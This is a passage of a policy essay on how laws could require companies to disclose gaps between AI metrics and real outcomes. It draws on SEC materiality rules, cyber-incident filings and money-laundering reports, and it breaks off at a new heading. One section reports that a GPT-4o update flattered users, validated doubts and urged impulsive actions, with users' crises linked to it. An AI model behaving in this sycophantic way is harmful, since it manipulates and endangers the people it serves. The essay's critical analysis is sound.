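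A threshold can also distort the trend in the harm that companies do report. Massachusetts makes factories disclose their toxic releases but exempts those that use less than a set amount of a chemical. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases may have come from factories that no longer had to report. Ranking factories into quarters by their releases could put up to 45% of them in the wrong quarter. Likewise, if 100 equally large companies each reported a gap of 1.1 points and half of them then fell below the threshold by reducing their gap to 0.9, the reported total would fall by 50% while the actual harm fell by 9%.

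One solution is to lower the threshold for the worst harms. Under the federal programme for toxic releases, as Bennear describes, most factories report a chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it, or otherwise use more than 10,000. The government cut the threshold to 100 pounds for lead and 10 pounds for mercury. Another solution is to ask organisations below the threshold for a short annual return with their rate and number of users, so that the regulator can see the trend and any cluster just under the threshold. The returns are worth little if nobody checks them, and checking is expensive. If HHS had investigated a random 1% of the smaller breaches, it would have had 743 extra investigations, more than its whole caseload of larger breaches from that year. A sample of one in a thousand would be affordable and would still give organisations some reason to count honestly.

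### A crude number or an uncheckable judgement

Standards based on judgement can fail too, and their failures are harder to see. Dharmapala could find 151 extra observations below $75 million only because the threshold was public and companies had to state their float. If the duty had applied to companies "large enough to matter to investors", some would presumably have persuaded themselves that they weren't, and no researcher could have counted them.

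Lawmakers sometimes choose a number for this reason. Most American states require organisations to notify people of a data breach "without unreasonable delay" or use similar wording, which Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) calls difficult to enforce. Only 20 states set a number of days. In 2025 California replaced its wording with a 30-day limit. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse campaigns for stronger privacy law and supported the change, so it isn't neutral, but its point is hard to dispute. A customer who knows when the company discovered the breach can tell that a letter on day 45 missed a 30-day limit, but would need a lawyer to judge whether 45 days was an unreasonable delay.

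A gap in outcomes is much harder to check than a date. The $75 million threshold was clear, yet companies still had some freedom to decide which shares counted. The argument for a crude number therefore depends on who can recalculate the figure it applies to. The health authority can work out missed visits from hospital records without asking the clinic, so a 1-point threshold there is a real constraint, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. Only the developer has the data and the tool to detect signs of distress in private chatbot conversations. A 0.15% threshold would look precise, but unless an independent auditor had the right to rerun the calculation, outsiders could check it no better than the developer's judgement.

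## Principles-based materiality tests and the filings they produce

A drafter may prefer a test based on judgement when outsiders can't recalculate a number. American securities law has used such a test for half a century, and public companies make the first decision about which facts are material. The test serves investors, so it is only a precedent for a rule meant to protect users. But courts have worked out its details in many cases, and since December 2023 companies have had to apply it to cyberattacks, and their filings are public.

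### The reasonable investor

The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote. A fact missing from the statement is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision about how to vote. The lower court had required only that a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The justices rejected this looser test because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Later cases extended the Supreme Court's test to decisions to buy or sell shares.

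In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company as a whole. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while the talks were under way.

Suppose the vendor of the scheduling model is a listed company worth $500 million. It learns that the model leaves 60,000 more patients a year without a visit across 300 clinics. It estimates a 15% chance that health authorities will make the clinics stop using the model, and a $200 million loss if they do. The expected loss is 0.15 × $200 million = $30 million, or 6% of the company's value. Few investors would ignore an expected loss of that size, though the Court set no threshold at which one becomes material, and judges rarely do the calculation.

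SEC staff addressed small errors in financial statements in *Staff Accounting Bulletin 99* (1999). Many accountants had treated an error below 5% as immaterial. Under the bulletin, a company may start with that assumption but must then consider all other relevant facts. A smaller error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raises managers' pay or conceals something unlawful. If the vendor left $1.2 million of refunds to unhappy clinics out of its accounts, the error would be 3% of a $40 million profit, but it would probably still be material if managers' bonuses depended on that $1.2 million. A metric-outcome gap usually involves no accounting error, though, so the bulletin applies to most gaps only by analogy.

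The company in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) made about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy, Zicam. Doctors had told it that some users had lost their sense of smell, but it kept forecasting strong growth. It argued that the complaints couldn't be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court disagreed, because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and investors know that they do. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) summarises the ruling as "materiality not reducible to numerical thresholds". The Court added that complaints aren't material merely because they exist, so a company has to consider their source, content and context. If the vendor's trial found six emergency admissions with the model and two without it, the vendor couldn't justify silence solely on the grounds that the difference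 wasn't statistically significant. It might still be entitled to stay silent if doctors had reviewed the six cases and found other causes.

The SEC's 2020 guidance on performance metrics comes closest to addressing gaps between a metric and the real outcome. It covers figures such as active customers or traffic growth that companies publish alongside their accounts. Under the guidance, a company should define each metric, explain how it is calculated and why it is useful to investors, and describe how managers use it. If the company changes the calculation, it should consider disclosing the reasons and the effect. It should also add any other information investors need to avoid being misled. A vendor that advertises a 10% rise in bookings should therefore explain that two patients may share one slot, which would alert a careful reader. But the guidance doesn't require the vendor to publish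 bookings or to measure missed visits.

A company doesn't always have to disclose a material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the SEC's main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. The vendor's duty to disclose must come from something besides materiality, such as an earlier statement that would be misleading without the fact, or a required item on an SEC form. In its annual and quarterly reports, the vendor must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its results, which could include the missed visits. Between those reports, companies announce important events on Form 8-K, which has no item for AI.

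### Serious harms that investors can ignore

If the vendor were instead a division of a technology company worth $2 trillion, the model, the clinics, the 60,000 patients and the expected loss of $30 million would all be the same, but the loss would be 0.0015% of the company's value instead of 6%. A reasonable investor would hardly notice it. The investor test is therefore least sensitive at the largest companies, which also tend to have the most users.

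A severe harm can still fail the materiality test. If a chatbot contributed to 30 suicides a year and the company settled each case for $10 million, it would pay $300 million a year, or 0.5% of an annual profit of $60 billion. Investors might care about the deaths for other reasons, such as the risk of new laws or a loss of customers. But a company that expected neither could argue in good faith that the deaths were immaterial.

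Under the investor test, a company that reports a harm only when the cost is foreseeable will often report it years after users could have acted on the information. Defenders of the test can reply that serious harm eventually becomes expensive, and a judge in New Mexico did order Meta to pay $25 billion. But that order came in 2026, and the trial centred on a data leak that became public in 2018. If a harm is so diffuse that nobody sues, the company may never face a cost.

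The EU uses double materiality, under which a company also reports its effects on people and the environment. The reporting standards under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive make severity the main test for actual harm, based on how grave the harm is, how widespread it is, and how hard it is to remedy. For potential harm, the company also considers likelihood, but severity takes precedence if human rights are at stake. A separate standard covers consumers and end-users.

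This test gives the same result whether the vendor is worth $500 million or $2 trillion, because in both cases 60,000 people go without a visit, and some of them will have an illness that doctors can no longer reverse. The chatbot deaths would almost certainly be material too.

Double materiality changes whose interests count, but the company still decides what is material, and no fixed figure defines "widespread" or "grave". Disclosure is slow because the reports are annual. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which would probably exclude the smaller vendor. An AI rule could use the three parts of severity without adopting the size limits or leaving the decision entirely to the company.

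American policy is moving away from impact materiality. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules, which courts and the agency itself had kept from taking effect. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called materiality the "North Star" for disclosure, and according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), he wants financial materiality to be the only standard.

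### The argument over AI disclosure

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to advise the agency, adopted a recommendation on AI on 4 December 2025. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) show 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. FindKnowDo's *SEC IAC to Consider Draft Recommendation on AI Oversight and Disclosure* (2025) quotes the draft, under which companies would:

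- adopt a definition of artificial intelligence
- disclose how their board oversees its use, if it does
- report how they are using AI and, if material, its effects on internal operations and on consumer-facing matters

The committee's reason was a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose, as Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. One company may use "AI" for a chatbot and another for any statistical model, so investors can't compare their disclosures. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the draft would have fitted the new guidance into existing disclosure items.

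Atkins objected the same day, saying that companies already have to report material AI matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He preferred to rely on "current principles-based rules", as quoted in Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) predicted that the recommendation would probably not lead to rules or guidance. A year later, the SEC does not appear to have issued either.

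Atkins is right that the existing rules can cover an AI system that threatens a company's results. His argument is weaker for gaps between a system's metric and its real outcomes, because a company can't judge whether an outcome is material if it has never measured it. The committee's draft wouldn't have solved this either, because its clause on consumer-facing effects applies only "if material" and none of its three parts would require a company to measure what happens to consumers.

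Strauss and colleagues of the Social Science Research Council studied what companies disclose about AI under the current rules. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text. It rated 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google made between 9 and 14 filings each, together less than 1% of the total, although far more people use their products than those of most other companies in the data.

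These figures show that companies' 8-K filings about AI mostly report good news. They don't show how much bad news companies withheld, since nobody has a list of the events they should have reported. The researchers also don't compare these filings with 8-K filings on other subjects, which may be just as positive.

The paper recommends a new 8-K item for AI incidents, along with SEC guidance, an annual section on AI, stronger enforcement and tighter limits on staying private. Companies would file under the new item when an incident meaningfully affects operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Examples include a model that misprices loans and an error that forces a company to compensate many customers.

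The researchers also suggest a way to decide which events to review. A company would watch for statistically significant departures from past levels in its *key performance indicators* (KPIs), the figures managers use to follow the business. A departure would prompt lawyers to review whether a filing is due, but it wouldn't settle whether the event was material. This avoids mistaking statistical significance for importance, although a platform with very large samples would have to review many trivial changes.

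For metric-outcome gaps, the choice of indicators matters more than the statistics. The paper's examples include daily users, time on the platform, click-through rates and sales conversions, which companies often optimise. At the clinic, a 10% jump in bookings would prompt a review, but the reviewers would see good news and probably stop there. If bookings stayed level while missed visits rose, nothing would prompt a review. The paper also lists harmful-output rates, which are closer to an outcome but still measure the model's behaviour rather than what happens to its users. A company could fix this by adding at least one independent outcome measure to its indicators.

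When the paper came out, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so it had to explain how the SEC could reach them. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November 2026 and now has to file 8-Ks like any other listed company. WJLTA's *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* argues that the materiality principle is broad enough to cover the main risks of such companies, such as accumulated losses, lawsuits over training data, dependence on suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and a model failure that spreads to other businesses. These all matter to shareholders, but a chatbot could leave its users worse off for years without causing any of them.

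### What companies filed after cyberattacks

Strauss and colleagues would model the AI item on Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, which they think has made disclosures timelier and easier to compare. Since 18 December 2023, most listed companies have had to file under this item within four business days of determining that a cybersecurity incident is material. They must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

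At first, many companies filed without finding anything material. Hunton's *An Update on the SEC’s Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* counted six filers after two months and noted that several of the incidents didn't seem financially material. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024) counted 11 filers by late March 2024, nine of which had identified no material impact. Others filed before they had decided either way. These companies were presumably being cautious, since an unnecessary filing carried less legal risk than a late one.

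The SEC's staff responded on 21 May 2024. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024) explains that the director of the Division of Corporation Finance urged companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents. They could disclose other incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events". If a company later found such an incident to be material, it would have four business days to file again under Item 1.05.

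The law firm Debevoise keeps a tracker of these filings. The table combines counts from Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) with later tracker totals reported by ComplianceHub (2026). The table's figures are numbers of companies, not incidents or documents, and the first figure for Item 8.01 covers filings from January 2024 onward.

| Period | Item 1.05 (mandatory) | Named a material impact in the first Item 1.05 filing | Item 8.01 (voluntary) |
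|---|---|---|---|
| Before the staff statement | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| From the statement to the end of 2024 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Total by 21 May 2026 | 29 | Not reported | 50 |

The statement seems to have had more effect on which item companies used than on how often they disclosed. The number of companies filing under either item rose from about 4.5 a month to about 5, while the share using the mandatory item fell from 74% to 24%. Mandatory filings also became more informative, with the share of companies naming a material impact at the outset rising from 2 in 17 to 5 in 9. These numbers are small, and the mix of attacks may also have changed.

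Mandatory filings under Item 1.05 then almost stopped. If Debevoise counted the same way throughout, only three more companies filed under that item between the end of 2024 and May 2026, while about 16 more filed under Item 8.01.

Other counts differ. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found 15 companies under Item 1.05 and 26 under Item 8.01, but its count started in April 2024. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* found that only the last of the 26 companies that filed by the end of 2024 initially stated a material impact on both its operations and its financial condition. This is compatible with Debevoise's count of seven, which includes companies that named only one kind of impact. The count that differs most is from edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial dataset that listed 71 Item 1.05 incidents at 48 companies in mid-June 2026.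 The two trackers' counts are only a few weeks apart, so the difference of 19 companies is probably due to different rules for what to include. On either count, about 1% or fewer of America's roughly 4,700 exchange-listed companies have used Item 1.05.

### Too few reports, or about the right number

Five companies have filed under both items, and all five began with Item 8.01, according to Vaquill's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)*. So about nine in ten of the companies that made a voluntary filing never reported the incident as material. Most of the incidents may have been minor, but a company that has already told the public something may also feel less pressure to conclude that an incident was material. ComplianceHub suggests that some companies use the voluntary item as a safe harbour. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because companies don't publish why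 they decided an incident was immaterial.

AT&T's case shows that a data breach can be important to customers before the company knows whether it is material to investors. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records for nearly all its customers. It had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to affect its finances materially. SEC staff asked why AT&T had used that item when it had not determined that the incident was material. AT&T replied that an incident could be material even if it had no material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

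Qualitative factors still count. Debevoise notes that the staff, in its statement, told companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, as well as possible lawsuits and investigations. Vaquill points out that an attack costing less than 1% of revenue could be material if it took a customer service offline for a week. But in both cases, harm to customers matters because of its effect on the company.

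The timing of the filings is more encouraging. Companies can easily postpone the filing deadline by delaying the materiality decision that starts the clock, but in Debevoise's 2025 data the median time from detection to filing was 4.5 business days and the average was 7.88, which is evidence that many companies decide quickly. The data leave out companies that never made a decision, however. Cyberattacks also put pressure on managers that a slow rise in missed visits does not, because systems go down, hackers publish stolen files, and other laws require letters to customers.

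EU financial firms report far more often under DORA, whose thresholds are mostly numeric. They filed 0.18 reports per firm in 2025, compared with about 0.003 Item 1.05 filings a year per listed American company, by Debevoise's count. Much of the difference has causes other than the type of threshold. DORA covers ordinary technical failures as well as attacks, banks are frequent targets, and DORA reports go to regulators, while an 8-K is public and can move the share price. Still, the two regimes have different weaknesses. Many DORA reports involved few clients or none, while Item 1.05 filings are so rare that a serious incident could easily go unreported.

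Weak enforcement may contribute to the low count. ComplianceHub found no SEC action specifically for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, although the agency has punished misleading statements about earlier attacks. In December 2024 the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings, over its disclosures about a 2021 breach. The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures didn't specify which factors to consider, who should assess materiality or how to document the assessment. An AI rule based on judgement should require companies to specify all three in advance and to record decisions not to report. An inspector could then review a sample of those decisions, which is the only practical way to find out how much a principles-based test misses.

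Banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, the cyber rule. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists 2025 submissions from manufacturers, a bank and consumer groups. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks the SEC to apply any changes to its cyber rules equally to foreign companies. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda wants to simplify Item 106, the annual companion to Item 1.05. The SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to Item 1.05. However, A&O Shearman describes what looks like a line-by-line review of the wider disclosure rules, with the first final rules expected in early 2027.

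The same review could make event-based filings more important. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2026). A company that discovered a gap in January might then have no regular report due until the summer. Strauss and colleagues argue that if quarterly reports end, stronger event-based disclosure should replace them.

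Even a regulator that favors principles-based rules finds fixed thresholds useful. The SEC (2026) proposed in November to make its executive pay rules more "principles-based", but the proposal keeps a fixed threshold for disclosing perks such as private flights. It would raise that threshold from $10,000 to $150,000 rather than ask each company to judge which flights a reasonable investor would care about.

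### Two kinds of money-laundering report

American banks file one report based on a fixed threshold and another based on judgement. A bank must file a *currency transaction report* when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. It must file a *suspicious activity report* when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves crime, generally if the transaction amounts to at least $5,000. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions filed about 20.8 million currency transaction reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them.

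Each type of report can catch cases that the other misses. A criminal can avoid the $10,000 threshold by depositing $9,000 at a time, but splitting deposits for that purpose is itself a crime, and a bank that notices the pattern should file a suspicious activity report. A bank employee who sees nothing odd about a shop owner's $40,000 in cash still has to file a currency report, which an investigator may later connect with other evidence.

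Suspicion-based reports are vulnerable to the problem in Takáts's "crying wolf" model. A bank in the model can see how suspicious a transaction looks, but the government can't verify what the bank saw. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, and pays no fine for reporting an innocent one. It therefore compares the cost of filing a report with the fine it might avoid. If a report costs *c*, the fine is *F*, and the government discovers an unreported crime with probability *d*, the bank reports any transaction whose chance of being criminal is above

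*c* / (*d* × *F*)

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transactions, 100 of them criminal. One hundred transactions look very suspicious, and half of those are criminal. Another 1,000 look slightly odd, and 3% of those are criminal. The remaining 98,900 look normal but include 20 crimes. A report costs $30, and the government discovers one unreported crime in five. Investigators have time to check 100 reports, which they choose at random.

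| Fine | Bank reports if the chance of crime is above | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1.5% | 1,100 | 80 | About 7 |
| $1 million | 0.015% | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 on average |

With the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, and investigators find almost none of the crimes among them. The bank also has no reason to keep examining transactions. The example exaggerates the damage, since real reports contain details that investigators can use to rank the reports. But ranking takes time and software, and it works only if the bank includes useful details.

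Takáts found American data consistent with the model. Fines and reports rose in the years he studied, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. Other causes are possible, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after 2001. Today's 4.6 million reports come to about 18,000 every working day, which shows the scale of the sorting task but not how many reports are useless.

Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $270 fee would raise the cost of a report to $300, so even with a $10,000 fine for failing to report, the bank would again report only transactions with more than a 15% chance of being criminal. Regulators can also reduce defensive filing by clarifying what they don't need. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that a transaction near $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file a suspicious activity report. They also confirmed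 that banks don't have to document decisions not to file, which saves work but makes under-reporting harder to detect.

The SEC's experience with Item 1.05 fits the model of cautious filers, though on a tiny scale. Its staff gave companies a separate place to disclose incidents that might not be material, rather than reducing penalties or charging a fee. For AI, a regulator could make empty reports more work to file by requiring each one to include the outcome data, the comparison group and the number of people affected. A clinic that reports every bad month out of caution would have to gather this information each time, while one that already measures missed visits properly would have little to add.

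## Combining numbers and judgement in one rule, tested on cases

Companies can stay just below a fixed threshold, while outsiders have little to check in a test based on judgement. A drafter can reduce both problems by using a number as the starting point for deciding whether to report a gap and letting judgement override it. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how much harm results from failing to report a material gap and from reporting an immaterial one.

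### The price of a missed gap

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 deployments of AI systems, and 100 of them have a material gap between the metric and real outcomes. A loose trigger produces reports on 90 of those 100, but also on 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false reports. A strict trigger produces reports on 60 of the 100 and on 0.5% of the rest, which adds about 50 false reports. About 15% of reports identify a material gap under the loose trigger, compared with about 55% under the strict one.

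The loose trigger finds 30 more gaps and adds about 445 false reports. It is the better choice if a missed gap costs more than about 15 times as much as a false report. If *b* is the share of deployments with a gap that matters, the break-even ratio is

(0.05 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.60) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

| Share of deployments with a gap that matters | Real reports, loose trigger | Real reports, strict trigger | Loose is better if a missed gap costs more than |
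|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 150 false reports |
| 1% | 15% | 55% | 15 false reports |
| 5% | 49% | 86% | 3 false reports |
| 10% | 67% | 93% | 1.4 false reports |

Nobody knows the true share, and a small survey would give only a rough estimate. If a regulator audited 300 randomly chosen deployments and found three gaps, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 70.

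The cost of a false report is easier to change. If a missed gap costs $200,000 on average and an unnecessary public report costs $50,000 in legal work and lost business, the ratio is 4 and the strict trigger costs less in total, at $10.5 million against $26.8 million for the loose one. If the report goes confidentially to the regulator and costs $2,000 of staff time, the ratio is 100 and the loose trigger costs less, at $3.0 million against $8.1 million. This is a good argument for a loose trigger at the confidential stage and a stricter one for publication. But a confidential report prevents harm only if the regulator acts on it, since patients and users never see it.

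The regulator also has to read the reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over requiring companies to report every AI incident and near miss. Supporters argue that wide reporting reveals harms that look trivial one at a time, but it burdens the authorities, especially if someone has to review each report by hand. If the regulator can investigate only 200 reports a year and picks them at random, it will find about 31 of the 90 real gaps reported under the loose trigger. Under the strict trigger, it can investigate all 110 reports and find 60 real gaps.

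Written rebuttals can do some of this sorting. Suppose companies that cross the loose trigger may explain why their gap doesn't matter, and their explanations remove 396 of the 495 false reports and, by mistake, 5 of the 90 real ones. That leaves 184 reports, 85 of them real, and the regulator can investigate them all. If companies also explained away a third of the real gaps, only 60 would remain, alongside 99 false reports, and the strict trigger would have done better. The regulator would then have time for 41 more investigations. If it used them to check a random sample of the 426 rebuttals, it would expect to find about three that dismissed a real gap, probably enough to discover the problem. The combined rule therefore depends on someone inspecting the rebuttals.

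### An illustrative rule

American health-data law already works partly in this way. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* presumes that any improper use or disclosure of health records is a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation has to consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the records are, who received them, whether that person actually saw them, and how far it has reduced the risk. It should keep this assessment on file, or it can skip the assessment and notify people. The number of people affected determines how soon the organisation must tell the government and whether it must tell the media, but not whether a breach occurred.

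In the rule below, a number creates the presumption instead. No legislature has adopted the rule, and its figures are examples open to debate. The duty to report falls on the vendor or platform, which pools data from all its customers. The regulator has already set the outcome measure, the baseline, and the harm weights, which are 1 for mild harms such as poorer sleep and 20 for serious ones such as going without a needed treatment.

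1. *Log.* The company records every measured rise in a listed harm, and every written objection from staff who test the system. The log stays inside the company, but the regulator can ask to see it.
2. *Numeric screen.* If a gap passes the tests for size, duration and population, the law presumes that it is reportable.
3. *Report or rebuttal.* Within 90 days of the end of data collection, the company sends the regulator a confidential report or writes a rebuttal. It may argue that the measurement is wrong or too imprecise, or that something other than the system caused the gap. It may not argue that the optimised metric looks good. It sends the regulator a list of its rebuttals every quarter, so that inspectors can choose which to read.
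4. *Override.* Whatever the numbers, the company sends a brief notice within three days of a credible sign that the system is contributing to death, serious injury or similarly grave harm.
5. *Publication.* The regulator publishes a report at once if people could use it to protect themselves. Otherwise it publishes after six months, unless the company has closed the gap by then.

| Test | Sample figure | Reason |
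|---|---|---|
| Size | The harm is at least 10% more common than at baseline | Smaller rises are hard to tell apart from changes in the survey, the detection tool or the mix of users |
| Duration | 28 days in total within a year | Most reactions to novelty fade within a month, and a running total stops a company from switching a feature off just before the deadline |
| Population | 10,000 weighted person-years in a year, or 5% of the people in any listed group (1% if the harm is serious) | The total covers thinly spread harm on large platforms, and the share covers small organisations and concentrated harm |

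The 10,000 weighted person-years could be 10,000 people sleeping slightly worse for a year, or 500 people going without a treatment they need. A gap has to pass both the population test and the size test, so two extra hospital admissions at a large vendor wouldn't create a presumption by themselves, though they might still require a notice under the override.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

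OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

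OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no problems with the update, and in A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users, people seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite four employees who said that users who got the update were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks and decided to release the update.

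Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A log of testers' objections would have settled which account is right, and under the illustrative rule there would have been one before the release.

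By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update ran for about five days, short of the 28 in the numeric screen. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If all of them used the update for the full five days, a mild harm would have to affect about 730,000 people, or 0.15%, to reach 10,000 person-years. A serious harm would have to affect only about 36,500 to meet the screen. No one had an outcome figure, so OpenAI couldn't have known whether the harm reached either number.

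The last part of the rule to apply is the override. Many of the early complaints were about absurd praise, such as the chatbot saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. But OpenAI later connected this kind of behaviour to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. A cautious company would have sent a notice by 30 April, three days after recognising the problem, while a less cautious one could have argued that flattery isn't a sign of serious injury. The notice could leave out the number of people harmed, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the facts that may be hard to assess when a company first reports.

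The five days may also be the wrong duration. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. That version stayed in use until a less validating model, GPT-5, replaced it as the default in August. The gap closed on 29 April if the March version is the baseline, but lasted more than four months if the baseline is the model before it. Over that longer period, about 30,000 mildly harmed people, or 0.006% of weekly users, would have been enough to reach the population figure. Sidhu and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in the European Commission's reporting template, which includes a question about when an incident ended but doesn't define whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A rule should define the end as the day the harm stopped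 and use the last version without the problem as the baseline.

Even with the longer duration, the numeric screen would have been slow. A survey covering April to June would have made a report due by 28 September, after GPT-5 had replaced the earlier model. The override could have worked sooner, but only on information that reached the company, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many crises the chatbot caused, because there was no comparison group, but knowledge of a single death or hospital admission would probably have been enough to require a notice.

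It did have one warning from outside its usual metrics. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone. But the finding was a reason not to treat more frequent use as a sign that users were doing well, and to run a holdout that measured their wellbeing.

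### The health-cost algorithm

In the second, older case, a gap lasted for years without public outcry. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their health needs.

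Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients but underestimated Black patients' health needs relative to White patients'. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. They also found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which they attribute to barriers such as poor access to care and lower trust in the health system.

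The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's data covered about 100,000 patient-years from 2013 to 2015, and the top 3% qualified. So the change amounts to roughly 860 places over three years, or 7% of the Black patient-years.

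A real algorithm probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. When the researchers trained new models, the share was 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions. By that comparison, about 380 places would have gone to different patients, or 3% of the Black patient-years. The vendor later confirmed the bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. If the pattern at the hospital held across those patients, the algorithm passed over between 14,000 and 32,000 sicker Black patients a year. Either figure exceeds 10,000 person-years even at the lowest weight.

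Under the illustrative rule, a report based on the 2013 data would have been due by 31 March 2014, more than five years before the researchers published in October 2019. The vendor couldn't have rebutted the presumption by showing that its cost predictions were accurate. It might have argued that the programme was partly meant to save money, which the researchers accept is a reasonable aim. The regulator would have to settle that dispute when it chose the outcome measure, because a vendor that can redefine the goal after seeing the results can explain away almost any gap.

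The case also shows why the rule tests groups separately. The programme had a fixed number of places, so the overall share of patients admitted was the same however poorly the algorithm ranked them. A test by need would detect part of the problem where the law makes tests by race difficult. The patients ranked highest by the cost model had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while those ranked highest by the health model had 14.8%.

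The vendor worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. In the vendor's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, not a working product, but it suggests that the six months before publication could be enough for a vendor to make real progress.

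### A small employer

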